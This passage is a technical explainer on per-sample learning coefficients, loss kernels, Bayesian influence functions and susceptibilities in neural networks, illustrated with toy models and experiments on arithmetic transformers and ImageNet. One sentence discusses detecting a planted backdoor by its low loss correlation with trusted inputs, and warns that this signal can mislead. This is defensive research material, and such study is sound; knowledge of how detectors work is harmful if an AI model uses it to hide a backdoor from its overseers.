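The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the same local posterior as before, which depends on the loss on the whole dataset. The procedure has three steps.

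1. Run SGLD from the trained weights on the whole dataset's loss, as for an ordinary LLC estimate.
2. At each sampled weight setting, record the loss of every input of interest.
3. For each input, average the recorded losses, subtract its loss at $w^*$ and multiply by $n\beta$.

The second step requires running the network on all the inputs of interest at each sampled setting, but no extra gradients. For 3,000 images of handwritten digits and a small classifier, 1,000 sampling steps took Adam about 30 seconds on a laptop.

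Averaging the scores over the dataset gives back the ordinary estimate:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat\lambda(x_i) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\,L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\right) = \hat\lambda$$

This is the estimator of Lau and colleagues, so the per-sample LLCs divide the existing estimate among the inputs. Adam scales the score by a different constant and treats the scores as adding up to the LLC, whereas here they average to it. The constant is the same for every input, so it doesn't change their order, but raw values from the post are on a different scale.

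The same run can also score inputs outside the dataset. Their losses do not affect the sampling, and these inputs do not count towards the average.

### Why the score is not a learning coefficient

Despite its name, the per-sample LLC is not the learning coefficient of the input's own loss. One would estimate that coefficient using the data-refined LLC with a dataset containing only $x$. The sampler would then follow $\ell(x; w)$ alone, and the result would approximate the exponent in the volume law for that loss if $w^*$ were a minimum of the loss.

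To estimate the per-sample LLC, the sampler uses the loss on all the data but records only the loss on $x$. This procedure does not measure how a volume shrinks as the tolerance on $x$'s loss goes to zero. The integral that converted an average rise in loss into an exponent also no longer applies, because it required the posterior to penalise the same loss that the estimator averages.

A per-sample LLC can therefore be negative even when training has reached a minimum, because weights that minimise the average loss need not minimise the loss on each input. For the whole dataset, a negative estimate is a sign that training stopped somewhere other than a minimum, as *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) also notes.

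For example, suppose that near the trained weight $b = 0$, 99 inputs have loss $b^2/2$ and one has loss $5 - b^2/2$. The average loss still has its minimum at $b = 0$. With $\gamma = 0$, the 99 inputs score 0.51 and the other scores $-0.51$. A mislabelled photograph could behave like this if the network has not memorized its label. The network gives the correct label a high probability, so it gives the recorded label a very low one. Random changes to the weights make the network less confident, which tends to raise the recorded label's probability and lower the loss.

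### A computation that only one input uses

A network with two weights shows what the score does respond to. Suppose there are 100 inputs, and both weights, $a$ and $b$, are zero after training. For 99 of the inputs the loss is $a^2/2$, and for the remaining one it is $b^2/2$. The average loss is

$$L_n = 0.99\,\frac{a^2}{2} + 0.01\,\frac{b^2}{2}$$

The two kinds of input are equally simple, since the loss on each depends on a single weight in the same way. Taken alone, each loss has a learning coefficient of $1/2$.

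With $n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 0$, the posterior is a Gaussian in which $a$ has variance $1/99$ and $b$ has variance 1. The weight $b$ moves about ten times as far as $a$ because changing it increases the loss on only one input in a hundred. Sampling from this posterior raises the average loss to about 0.005 on a common input and to 0.5 on the rare one. Multiplying these losses by $n\beta$ gives scores of 0.505 and 50.

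Each weight still contributes $1/2$ to the total. The 99 common inputs contribute $0.99 \times 0.505 = 0.5$ to the average and the rare input contributes $0.01 \times 50 = 0.5$, so the whole-dataset estimate is 1, the correct LLC for two independent weights. The next table gives the scores for other settings and for a dataset with ten copies of the rare input.

| Common inputs | Rare inputs | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Score of a common input | Score of a rare input | Average over the dataset |
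|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0.505 | 50 | 1 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 25 | 0.745 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 99 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.255 |
| 99 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.55 | 5.45 | 1 |

With ten copies, the rare input's score falls from 50 to 5.45, although its loss depends on $b$ exactly as before. Changing $b$ now raises the loss on the whole dataset more, so the sampled values of $b$ stay closer to zero.

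A general rule lies behind these numbers. Suppose a fraction $h$ of the inputs depends on a set of weights that no other input uses, and that this set contributes $\lambda_g$ to the total LLC. If those inputs all have the same loss and $\gamma = 0$, each of them scores

$$\hat\lambda(x) = \frac{\lambda_g}{h}$$

at least when the loss is a pure power such as $b^2$ or $b^4$, or a sum of squares. The numerator measures how intricate the computation is, and the denominator is the share of inputs that use it. An input that relies on one weight of its own, in a dataset of 100, therefore gets a score of 50. So does an input that relies on 100 weights, if every other input relies on the same 100. A high score could mean either an intricate computation or a rarely used one, and the score alone does not settle which.

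Real inputs will usually depend on both common and rare computations. If the odd input in the example depended on $a$ as well as $b$, its score would be 50.5, and 99% of that would come from $b$, the weight it does not share with the other inputs.

One could argue that rarity should count as part of complexity. The coding theorem of Urdshals and colleagues connects the LLC to the number of bits needed to describe a model, and a weight that serves one input takes as many bits to describe as a weight that serves 99. On this view, the score measures how much of the model's total complexity is there for a given input. The rare input accounts for half of the total by itself, so its high score is correct. But the score then describes the input's share of the model's complexity, and the computation on that input is still as simple as any other in the network.

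### Leverage, curvature and the pull towards the trained weights

In linear regression, if the loss is half the squared error and $\gamma = 0$, the per-sample LLC is $n/2$ times the input's leverage, a standard statistical measure of how unusual the input is compared with the others. Leverage does not depend on the label, so mislabelling a data point would change the fitted line but not the point's per-sample LLC. In a neural network, a wrong label can raise the per-sample LLC, because training may use some weights only to fit that label.

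Adam argues that sampling has an advantage over ranking inputs by the gradient of their loss, since gradients shrink towards zero as training converges and can be small even when the loss rises steeply a short distance away. The two-weight example supports this, because if the rare input had loss $b^4$, its gradient and curvature at the trained weights would both be zero, but its score at $\gamma = 0$ would be 25.

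A stronger pull towards the trained weights reduces this advantage. At $\gamma = 1$ the rare input scores 50 times as high as a common one, but at $\gamma = 99$ it scores only twice as high. When the pull is much stronger than the curvature of the average loss, the sampler moves equally far in every direction, whatever the data. For a quadratic loss, the score is then about $n\beta/(2\gamma)$ times the sum of the curvatures of the input's own loss. It measures only how sensitive that loss is to changes in the weights, regardless of how many inputs share a computation.

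Some experiments use a very strong pull. For example, *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) sets $n\beta$ to 500 and $\gamma$ to 30,000 for a small transformer. The loss then outweighs the pull only in directions where the average loss has a curvature above 60. Studies that use pulls of different strengths may therefore measure rather different things, even if they all report per-input rises in loss.

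### Adding and multiplying in one transformer

Adam tested the score on mislabelled digits and planted phrases, which the network had to memorize, and on a task with both easier and harder cases. For the latter, a two-layer transformer learned to add modulo 10 and multiply modulo 29. Arithmetic modulo 10 keeps only the remainder after division by 10, so $7 + 5$ is 2. There are 100 possible additions and 841 possible multiplications.

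Every problem contained two full stops, two numbers and the answer. Multiplications began with both full stops, while additions had one before each number. Adam chose this format so that both tasks would have the same number and type of tokens, and differences between them could not come from the symbols alone. The sampling data also included the additions several times to give the two tasks equal weight.

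After 1,000 steps of SGLD, the scores came out in a sensible order. Multiplying by zero scored lowest, followed by adding zero and adding one. Among the multiplications, multiplying by one scored second lowest, some way above multiplying by zero. Adam points out that when one factor is zero, the network can simply output zero, but when one factor is one, it must also find the other number and copy it. Products involving two-digit numbers scored far higher than single-digit products and all the additions. The network made a few mistakes, but a plot of its losses beside the scores showed that the scores did not simply follow the losses.

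The order is consistent with the score measuring intricacy, but also with it measuring rarity. The additions have only single-digit numbers and answers, so two-digit numbers appear only in the multiplications. If the data contain every problem and the tasks have equal weight, each number from 1 to 9 is the answer to about 6.7% of the problems, and each number from 10 to 28 is the answer to about 1.7%. Zero is the most common answer, at 8.4%. Under the rule $\lambda_g/h$, a computation used for only one answer would score about four times as high for 17 as for 7, even if the two computations were equally simple.

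Repeating the additions until they made up half the data, instead of about 11%, also affected the scores. If the two tasks had used entirely separate weights, the repeats alone would have cut the addition scores by a factor of 4.7 and raised the multiplication scores by a factor of 1.8. Adam had a good reason to balance the tasks, but doing so partly determines which one looks more complex. Repeating the two-digit products in the same way would test how much of their high score comes from rarity.

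Adam and colleagues later ran an experiment in which rarity matters less. Their transformer learned addition and division modulo 97, with a separate vocabulary for each task, and reached perfect accuracy on its training data. Each answer belongs to 97 additions or 96 divisions, so answers are about equally common in both tasks. They took the expected rises in loss for 10,000 problems, normalised them and projected them onto the direction in which they varied most. This axis separated additions from divisions with an AUC of 0.931, meaning that a randomly chosen addition and division fall in the expected order 93% of the time. Frequency can hardly explain this separation, but it is still unclear whether the two tasks differ in complexity or in some other property that affects how their losses respond.

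### How the scores change with temperature

The arithmetic scores depended heavily on the temperature used when sampling with Adam, and the post seems to use the term inconsistently. It defines a high temperature as a low inverse temperature, which lets the sampler move further from the trained weights, but it explains the results as if a high temperature disturbed less of the network.

The software may be the cause. Adam used devinterp, a code library from the research organisation Timaeus. Its documentation, *devinterp.optim package*, describes a setting called "temperature" whose recommended value has the form $n/\log n$, which is the usual value of $n\beta$. A high "temperature" in the library would then be a high inverse temperature. If the post's plots use the library's labels, the explanation agrees with the theory.

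Adam coloured each product in a 29-by-29 multiplication table by its score, at three settings. The highest setting showed no strong pattern. As the setting decreased, low scores began to form spirals, each corresponding to one answer. In modular arithmetic, products with the same answer lie along such curves, so the spirals showed that the score had come to depend on the answer. Some additions also had high scores at the highest setting that fell quickly as it decreased.

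The loss traces changed as well. An input's loss trace is the list of its losses at each sampled weight setting, from which Adam subtracts the starting loss. Adam used t-SNE, a method that draws a map in which similar lists lie close together. At the high setting, the additions formed one diffuse group, while the multiplications split into groups by the number of digits, the presence of a zero and the range of the answer. The product $0 \times 0$ landed between the problems with zero as the first number and those with zero as the second. At the low setting, both tasks broke up into smaller groups by answer, and more of the multiplications joined the additions. (One passage in the post describes the additions and multiplications the other way round.)

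To explain this, Adam proposes that circuits differ in efficiency. A circuit here is any mechanism that affects the model's behaviour, and it is efficient if it strongly affects the total loss. Suppose someone had to scramble as many weights as possible while keeping a digit classifier above a certain accuracy. They would start with weights that help on a single odd-looking 7 and leave the ones that detect lines and curves until last. Under this hypothesis, the temperature determines how far the sampler gets in this order. At the high setting, it disturbs only inefficient circuits, such as memorized answers. At lower settings, it also disturbs circuits that many inputs rely on, and an input's score mostly reflects the most efficient disturbed circuit that the input uses.

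The two-weight example behaves this way if the setting is $n\beta$. The following values are for 99 common inputs, one rare input and $\gamma = 1$.

| $n\beta$ | Rise in a common input's loss | Rise in the rare input's loss | Score of a common input | Score of the rare input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.505 | 49.5 |

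At $n\beta = 1$ the sampler disturbs both weights substantially. At 100 it holds $a$ close to zero while $b$ still moves freely, and at 10,000 it holds both. Only the settings in between pick out the rare computation. The score also contains $n\beta$ as a factor, so the rare input's score keeps growing after its loss has almost stopped rising. A high score at a high setting does not necessarily mean the sampler did much damage.

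For the transformer, the evidence for the hypothesis is indirect. Adam did not identify any circuits in the network, and says that establishing a causal link would require experiments that intervene on it. The spirals could also come from noise in the weights of the output layer. This noise makes a particular answer more or less likely on every problem, so the losses on all problems with that answer rise and fall together. Adam and colleagues found this effect strong enough to recover the labels of inputs perfectly from ten sampling steps on an untrained network. Averaging over a finite run leaves some of this shared noise, which would give problems with the same answer similar scores whatever the network had learned.

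Another complication is that many SGLD steps use a minibatch that leaves out a given input, so they can damage the memorized answer for that input without any penalty on that step. Adam suggests that some memorization may therefore suffer at any temperature.

### What a trace estimates

A reader of the post objected to treating a trace as a meaningful sequence. Once SGLD has converged, its samples are random draws from the local posterior and their order carries no information, so many different traces would be equally valid for the same input. Before convergence the order matters, because the trace records the climb away from the trained weights. The reader therefore thought the two phases should be kept separate, and also suggested looking at the distribution of each input's losses instead of their sequence.

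Zach Furman, who later co-wrote *The Loss Kernel*, replied in the comments that the order is irrelevant to the method. What matters is that all the inputs have their losses recorded at the same sampled weights. Shuffling the samples would change nothing if every trace were shuffled in the same way. Multiplying two traces together, sample by sample, and averaging the result estimates

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\ell(x_1; w) - \ell(x_1; w^*)\right)\left(\ell(x_2; w) - \ell(x_2; w^*)\right)\right]$$

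where the average is over the local posterior. On this account SGLD is only a way of drawing samples, and the ideal trace is one that has converged and has little correlation from one step to the next. For a single input, the trace then estimates the distribution of its loss over nearby weights, and the per-sample LLC is the scaled mean of that distribution, measured from the starting loss.

Adam was less sure that the sampler's imperfections were harmless. Adam replied that the traces might group so well partly because an imperfect run already shows how the inputs behave over a range of temperatures. If so, better sampling would remove some of the structure in the maps.

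Poor convergence affects some scores more than others. In the two-weight example with $n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 0$, a step size of 0.001 lets $a$ reach its full spread within a few dozen steps, while $b$ needs a few thousand. Averaging over the first 1,000 steps gives a common input an expected score of 0.50, which is nearly correct, but gives the rare input only about 18 when its true score is 50. The inputs that the method is meant to single out take the longest to reach their correct scores, so a run that is too short understates how unusual they are.

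Furman's formula also requires both traces to come from the same run, as the reader pointed out and Adam agreed. In two separate runs the weights move independently, so multiplying the traces gives only the product of the two average rises, which the per-sample LLCs already contain. Within one run, the product also depends on whether the two losses tend to rise at the same weights. Subtracting the product of the averages leaves only the effect of the losses rising together, which is the covariance.

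## Comparing inputs by how their losses vary together

If two inputs depend on the same weights, their losses should usually have a positive covariance. Both losses rise when SGLD samples weights that damage the shared computation, and both stay low otherwise.

### The loss kernel

Adam and colleagues collect these covariances in a table with one row and one column per input, which they call the loss kernel:

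$$K(x, x') = \mathrm{Cov}\left[\ell(x; w),\ \ell(x'; w)\right]$$

The covariance is over the local posterior, so the loss traces from one sampling run are enough to estimate it. Inputs whose losses vary a lot tend to have large covariances with many others. To remove this effect, Adam and colleagues often use the normalized kernel, which is the correlation between the two losses and lies between $-1$ and $1$:

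$$R(x, x') = \frac{K(x, x')}{\sqrt{K(x, x)\,K(x', x')}}$$

In the earlier network with two weights, 99 common inputs have loss $a^2/2$ and one rare input has loss $b^2/2$. At $n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 0$, $a$ has variance $1/99$ and $b$ has variance 1. Any two common inputs have the same loss at every sampled setting of the weights, so the correlation between their losses is 1. The rare input's loss has zero covariance with theirs because $b$ varies independently of $a$.

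If $\gamma = 0$ and the score doesn't change with $n\beta$, an input's per-sample LLC is the average of its row of the kernel over the dataset, multiplied by $(n\beta)^2$. In the example, two common inputs have a covariance of about 0.000051, and the rare input has a covariance of 0.5 with itself. This gives $0.99 \times 0.000051 \times 10{,}000 = 0.505$ for a common input and $0.01 \times 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 50$ for the rare one, the same scores as before. The rare input's score comes entirely from its covariance with itself, whereas a common input's score comes from its covariances with all 99 inputs that use $a$.

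### The variance of one input's loss

The diagonal entry $K(x, x)$ is the variance of the loss on $x$ and gives a second score for each input. In Watanabe's theory, the sum of these variances over the training set estimates $2\nu/\beta$ when $n$ is large, where $\nu$ is the singular fluctuation. For a Bayesian learner with $\beta = 1$, the expected error on new data exceeds the expected error on the training data by about $2\nu/n$.

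In a regular model that can represent the true distribution, $\nu$ and $\lambda$ are both $d/2$. In singular models they generally differ, and according to *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) the geometrical meaning of $\nu$ is still unknown. The loss variance therefore lacks the LLC's interpretation as a volume exponent or a number of bits. Even its link to $\nu$ is loose in practice, because the theorem describes a fixed $\beta$ and a growing $n$. In their ImageNet experiment, Adam and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 20 with more than a million training images, so $\beta$ was tiny. The pull towards the trained weights was also strong.

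Scoring inputs by loss variance can give considerably different results from scoring them by per-sample LLC. The rare input's per-sample LLC is 99 times a common input's, but its loss variance is 9,801 times as large. The variance also doesn't show whether disturbing the parameters raises or lowers an input's loss. An input with loss $5 - b^2/2$ among inputs with loss $b^2/2$ has a negative per-sample LLC, because disturbing $b$ lowers its loss, but it has the same loss variance as the others.

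### Gradients and influence functions

A formula with gradients approximates the kernel without any sampling. Let $H$ be the Hessian of the average loss $L_n$ at a minimum $w^*$. If the loss is close to quadratic there, the local posterior is roughly a Gaussian centred on $w^*$ with covariance matrix $(n\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}$. For small changes in the weights, the loss on each input is roughly linear:

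$$\ell(x; w) \approx \ell(x; w^*) + \nabla\ell(x)^\top (w - w^*)$$

The covariance of two such linear functions is

$$K(x, x') \approx \nabla\ell(x)^\top \left(n\beta H + \gamma I\right)^{-1} \nabla\ell(x')$$

Two inputs have a positive covariance if the weight changes that lower one loss also tend to lower the other. Directions in which the average loss is flat affect the covariance most, because the sampler moves furthest along them. For example, suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and loss $\tfrac12(w - y)^2$, and half its inputs have the target $y = 1$ and half have $y = -1$. Training ends at $w = 0$, where the gradients are $-1$ and $1$ respectively. With $n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 0$, the formula gives a covariance of $0.01$ for inputs with the same target and $-0.01$ for inputs with opposite targets.

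Statisticians have long used nearly the same expression to measure the influence of individual data points. A classical influence function estimates how the loss on $x'$ would change if a training input $x$ counted slightly more and the model moved to its new minimum. The estimate is minus the gradient of the loss on $x'$, times the inverse Hessian of the total loss, times the gradient of the loss on $x$. The Hessian of a neural network has zero eigenvalues and therefore no inverse, so in practice researchers add a small constant to every eigenvalue. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the pull $\gamma$ plays the role of this constant.

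They also define the Bayesian influence function, which needs no Hessian. It measures how the average loss on $x'$ over the posterior changes when $x$ counts slightly more. Giving $x$ more weight makes the sampler visit parameter settings where the loss on $x$ is high less often. If the loss on $x'$ is also high at those settings, its average falls. The rate of change is $-\beta K(x, x')$, so the Bayesian influence function is the loss kernel with its sign reversed, up to a constant.

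The same covariances were already in use for ordinary Bayesian models. *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (Iba, 2023) traces them to work from 1997 on how sensitive a model is to each observation. Iba fitted a two-parameter distribution to the lifespans of 59 women from ancient Egypt, and the 59-by-59 matrix of covariances had only two large eigenvalues, one per parameter. Iba's explanation assumes a regular model, so one can't simply count large eigenvalues to find a neural network's effective number of parameters.

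The gradient formula can fail badly. In the two-weight network, every input's gradient is zero at the trained weights, so the formula gives zero for every pair. Kreer and colleagues derive the next term, which uses the Hessians of the two losses and gives the right answer here. If the rare input had loss $b^4$, even that term would be zero for it, although its loss would still vary. Sampling captures such cases. When the pull is much stronger than the curvature, however, the matrix in the formula is close to $I/\gamma$, and wherever the gradient term dominates, $R$ is nearly the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Sampling then adds little to calculating the cosine directly, which takes much less compute.

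Kreer and colleagues tested whether their covariances predict the effects of changing the training data. They retrained a small image classifier 100 times on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of labelled photographs, and compared the resulting test losses with the predictions. The Bayesian influence function did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical influence function. It did consistently better than the plain product of gradients, so sampling had captured something that the gradients alone had not.

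Kreer and colleagues got worse results with a language model, Pythia-14M, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The Bayesian influence function had an average rank correlation with the retrained losses of 0.110, compared with 0.198 for the product of gradients and 0.221 for EK-FAC. The standard deviations were all above 0.1, but 0.110 was the best score from a wide search over sampler settings. They attribute the low score to the difficulty of sampling from language models. In the larger Pythia-2.8B, the highest correlations were between tokens with related meanings, such as "3" and "three" or "She" and the French "elle". These examples are easy to interpret, but they were not checked by retraining.

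### Separate mechanisms and zero covariance

Adam and colleagues prove that losses have zero covariance when they depend on mechanisms with separate weights. Suppose the weights divide into two sets, and the loss on each training input depends on only one of them. The total loss and the penalty for moving away from $w^*$ are then each a sum of two terms, one for each set. The posterior is the exponential of minus their sum, so it is a product of two distributions, one for each set. The sampler therefore varies the two sets independently, and a loss that depends on one set has zero covariance with a loss that depends on the other.

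They tested this on the transformer that learned addition and division modulo 97. For 10,000 problems, half from each task, the covariances between additions and divisions were close to zero, while many within a task were much larger. They also mapped the problems with UMAP, which keeps close neighbours together, using $1 - R$ as the distance between two problems. The additions and divisions formed two separate clusters. The average rises in loss had already separated the tasks well along a single axis, so much of the difference was visible without covariances.

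A third, smaller cluster contained the divisions of zero, which all have the answer zero. Every other answer is also shared by 96 divisions, but none of those groups formed its own cluster, so the network may well handle zero differently.

The experiment agrees with the theorem, but it doesn't establish that the network uses separate mechanisms. Adam and colleagues say they don't understand the network well enough to check this. The separate vocabularies also meant that the weights representing the numbers were separate by design. And the converse of the theorem is false, since a small covariance or correlation can arise in several other ways:

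- **Cancellation.** Suppose that near the trained weights one loss changes as $p + q$ and another as $p - q$. Both inputs depend on both weights, but if $p$ and $q$ vary independently and by the same amount, the covariance is zero.
- **Tightly held weights.** The common inputs in the two-weight network have a covariance of only 0.000051 with one another, although they use exactly the same computation. Their correlation of 1 reveals the connection.
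- **One noisy weight.** Suppose the rare input has loss $a^2/2 + b^2/2$, so that it relies on $a$ as much as every other input does. At $n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 0$, its correlation with the others is only 0.01, because $b$ causes nearly all the variation in its loss. It would take tens of thousands of independent samples to distinguish this from zero.

The last case matters for detecting a backdoor (a behaviour planted in training and set off by a trigger) by its low correlation with trusted inputs. A low correlation may only mean that an input has one unusual ingredient.

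The losses of two inputs can also have positive covariance when no weight affects both. Suppose a third of the inputs have loss $u^2/2$, a third have $v^2/2$ and a third have $(u + v)^2/2$. The last group makes the sampler more likely to visit settings where $u$ and $v$ have opposite signs, so the sizes of $u$ and $v$ become correlated. With $\gamma = 0$, the losses of the first two groups have a correlation of 0.25.

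Adam and colleagues raise the further difficulty that the mechanisms in real networks may not lie in disjoint sets of weights, and might separate only after a change of coordinates. The proof still works if that change is a rotation, because the pull towards $w^*$ is equally strong in every direction. It doesn't work for changes that stretch some directions more than others.

### Correlations from shared labels

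Output-layer noise can make the losses of inputs with the same label highly correlated, even in a network that has learned nothing. This noise may also have produced the spirals in the multiplication table.

We can work out the size of this effect for an untrained classifier that gives ten digits equal probability. The output layer gives each digit a score, and a higher score makes the digit more probable. Suppose the sampler adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each score and changes nothing else. To first order, the loss on an image labelled $y$ changes by the average of the ten noise terms minus the noise on $y$. The losses on two images with the same label then have covariance $0.9\sigma^2$ and correlation 1. If the labels differ, the covariance is $-0.1\sigma^2$ and the correlation is about $-0.11$. The normalized kernel therefore depends only on the labels, which is why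 Adam and colleagues could recover them from an untrained network.

Training weakens the effect on inputs that the network classifies confidently, because when the correct answer has a probability near 1, a small change to the scores hardly changes the loss. The effect remains for inputs on which the network is still uncertain.

Adam and colleagues deal with the problem in their ImageNet maps by not counting images with the same label as neighbours. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) similarly leave out pairs of identical tokens when they study language models. These rules discard genuine similarities along with false ones, so the results can't show whether the network handles two pictures of the same breed of dog alike. Comparing the kernel with that of an untrained network would help to distinguish genuine similarities from false ones.

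### A map of ImageNet

Adam and colleagues also computed the kernel for Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 10,000 photographs that the network had not seen in training, and the computation took three hours on four A100 GPUs. The photographs whose losses were most strongly correlated often shared a colour, texture, shape or subject.

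To measure this structure, they compared it with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. A fox terrier, for example, is a kind of dog, which is a kind of mammal, which is a kind of animal. For each photograph, they found the 30 with different labels that had the highest correlation with it, and counted how many shared its category at each level of the hierarchy. More did than chance would predict, especially at the middle levels. On the UMAP map, animals and objects formed two large regions with fruit and vegetables between them, and dogs, primates and birds had separate areas within the animal region.

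The label effect is unlikely to explain this result, because matching labels were excluded and noise in the output scores tends to push the losses of different classes in opposite directions, as in the example with ten digits. The kernel also had almost no structure before training. Animals and objects began to separate by step 710, dogs formed a cluster by step 1,388, and finer groups appeared later. So the structure depends on what the network learned. But the network may have learned largely visual similarities, since animals that are close in WordNet also tend to look alike. Adam and colleagues leave open how the kernel relates to similarity between the network's internal activations, which would be the natural comparison.

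The map also depends on the sampler's settings. With $\gamma = 100$, neighbouring photographs tended to match in colour. As $\gamma$ rose towards 1,300, colour mattered less and the WordNet categories mattered more. The kernels also became nearly identical at high $\gamma$. The gradient formula may explain why. Once the pull dominates, the correlations approach the cosines between gradients, which don't depend on $\gamma$.

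Two inputs can switch from helping to harming each other. When Kreer and colleagues looked for training images that influence how Inception-v1 classifies a lemon, their method gave oranges a positive correlation with the lemon, while EK-FAC gave them the opposite sign. They suggest that both may be right, since oranges could help the network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another. Lee and colleagues observed such a reversal during training, in a small linear network that learned the features of plants and animals. The dog example improved the network's predictions for a sparrow while it was learning to tell animals from plants, then worsened them while it was learning to tell mammals from birds. When they measured the dog's effect by retraining without it, they found a similar pattern.

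### Similarity without complexity

The normalized kernel shows which inputs the network treats alike, but it doesn't rank them by complexity. Suppose one group of inputs depends on a single weight, with loss $a^2/2$, and another depends on 100 separate weights, with loss $(b_1^2 + \dots + b_{100}^2)/2$. The correlations are all 1 within each group and 0 between the groups. If the groups are the same size, $R$ doesn't show which has the more intricate computation. The unnormalized kernel keeps the sizes of the variations, but these depend on how common a computation is as well as how intricate it is, as the per-sample LLC does.

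The kernel also doesn't show which weights two inputs share, because the sampler perturbs all the weights at once. A high correlation between two photographs of dogs doesn't identify the layer or units that connect them. Kreer and colleagues list a related limitation in their conference slides for *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (2026), where they say it is unclear what their covariances can reveal about a model's internal structure. Locating the connection requires measuring how each input relates to each component separately.

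## Measuring how each input bears on each component

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure a susceptibility for every pair of an input and a component. The idea comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which its magnetization changes as an external field gets stronger. In a network, the data distribution corresponds to the field, and the susceptibility is the rate at which a quantity tied to one component changes as one input becomes slightly more common.

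### A derivative that needs no retraining

Let $\phi(w)$ be any quantity that depends on the weights, and let $\langle\phi\rangle$ be its average over the local posterior. Mixing a small share $h$ of the input $x$ into the data changes the average loss from $L(w)$ to $(1-h)L(w) + h\,\ell(x; w)$. This shifts the local posterior, and $\langle\phi\rangle$ shifts with it. The susceptibility of $\phi$ to $x$ is

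$$\chi_x(\phi) = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi(w),\ \ell(x; w) - L(w)\right]$$

The covariance is over the original posterior, so estimating it doesn't require changing the data. It equals the derivative because mixing in $x$ multiplies the probability of each weight setting by $e^{-n\beta h(\ell(x;w) - L(w))}$, up to a constant. The Bayesian influence function is essentially the special case where $\phi$ is the loss on another input.

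To study a component $C$, Baker and colleagues use its restricted loss, which is the rise in average loss when only that component's weights have moved:

$$\phi_C(w) = L(w_C, w_R^*) - L(w^*)$$

They chose this quantity because its scaled average over the component's weights is the weight-refined LLC estimate.

Each input has one susceptibility per component, so if the components are a network's 16 attention heads, each input has a vector of 16 numbers. In a language model, an input is a context together with the token that follows it, so the same token can have different vectors in different contexts.

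The earlier two-weight network, where 99 common inputs depend on $a$ and one rare input depends on $b$, gives an example of such vectors. The table treats each weight as a component and varies one at a time, with $n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 0$. The values are in millionths.

| Input | Susceptibility for $a$ | Susceptibility for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Common | −0.5 | 50 |
| Rare | 50 | −4,950 |

Each input has a negative susceptibility for the weight it uses. If the rare input becomes more common, the sampler keeps $b$ within a narrower range, and the expected increase in loss from moving $b$ falls. For a shift of 0.1% towards the rare input, the susceptibility predicts a fall of 10%, and the actual fall is 9%. A shift of 1% roughly doubles the rare input's share of the data. The predicted fall is then 99%, but the actual fall is 50%, because the susceptibility is a derivative and is only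 accurate for small shifts.

### A response, not a complexity

Neither shift changes the exact LLC of $b$, which is $1/2$. Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC, but in this example the shifts change only the expected rise at a finite temperature.

A component's susceptibilities also average to zero over the data distribution, whether its LLC is high or low, so they can't divide the LLC among inputs as the per-sample LLC does. Their size depends on how rare the input is, too. The rare input's susceptibility for $b$ is about 10,000 times as large as a common input's susceptibility for $a$, although each input uses its weight in the same way.

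The sign is harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues associate a negative value with a component that "expresses" a continuation, or helps to predict the token, and a positive value with one that suppresses the token, perhaps by favouring an alternative. But $a$ has no effect on the rare input in the table, and the susceptibility there is positive only because $a$ matters more to the average input. Subtracting each component's mean, as Baker and colleagues do before analysing their data, doesn't remove this ambiguity.

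Real heads show a similar problem. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) reports that every head in a small transformer has a positive raw susceptibility to repeated sequences, including the induction heads that predict them. This may be because the formal definition takes the covariance over a posterior in which all the weights vary, but counts $\phi_C$ only where the rest of the network is at its trained values. When an input is sensitive to many weights, increasing its share of the data makes those trained values more probable, which raises the input's susceptibility for every component. Comparing heads is therefore safer than reading the sign for a single head. Baker and colleagues also found no simple link between the signs of their susceptibilities and neurons known to promote or suppress particular tokens.

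### Heads and tokens in a small transformer

Baker and colleagues studied the two-layer, 3-million-weight transformer whose 16 heads Wang and colleagues had already classified. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and made a table with one row per token and one column per head. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the rows vary most.

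One direction explained 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. The susceptibilities of all the heads rise and fall together along this direction, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The next direction explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but when the heads of both layers are analysed together, the second direction separates the induction circuit from the other heads in all four training runs of the model.

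This is a check on how the method groups heads, because the earlier studies had identified the induction heads by other means. It is weaker evidence about single tokens. Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between a token's susceptibility for a head and how much ablating that head worsened the model's prediction of the token. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. It also means that a large susceptibility is not evidence that the model needs the head to predict that token.

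Wang, Baker and colleagues followed the same model through training in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025). They used UMAP to map the tokens by their 16 susceptibilities and coloured them by type. Early in training, the map was a thin strip with the types mostly mixed together. By the end, word endings, numbers, brackets and repeated sequences occupied separate bands, and the strip had thickened as the induction circuit formed. Maps of three other training runs looked similar.

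The map also had a "spacing fin" of spaces and newlines, which nobody had looked for. A token's position along the fin depended on how many other spacing tokens came just before it, which suggested that the model had a way of counting spaces.

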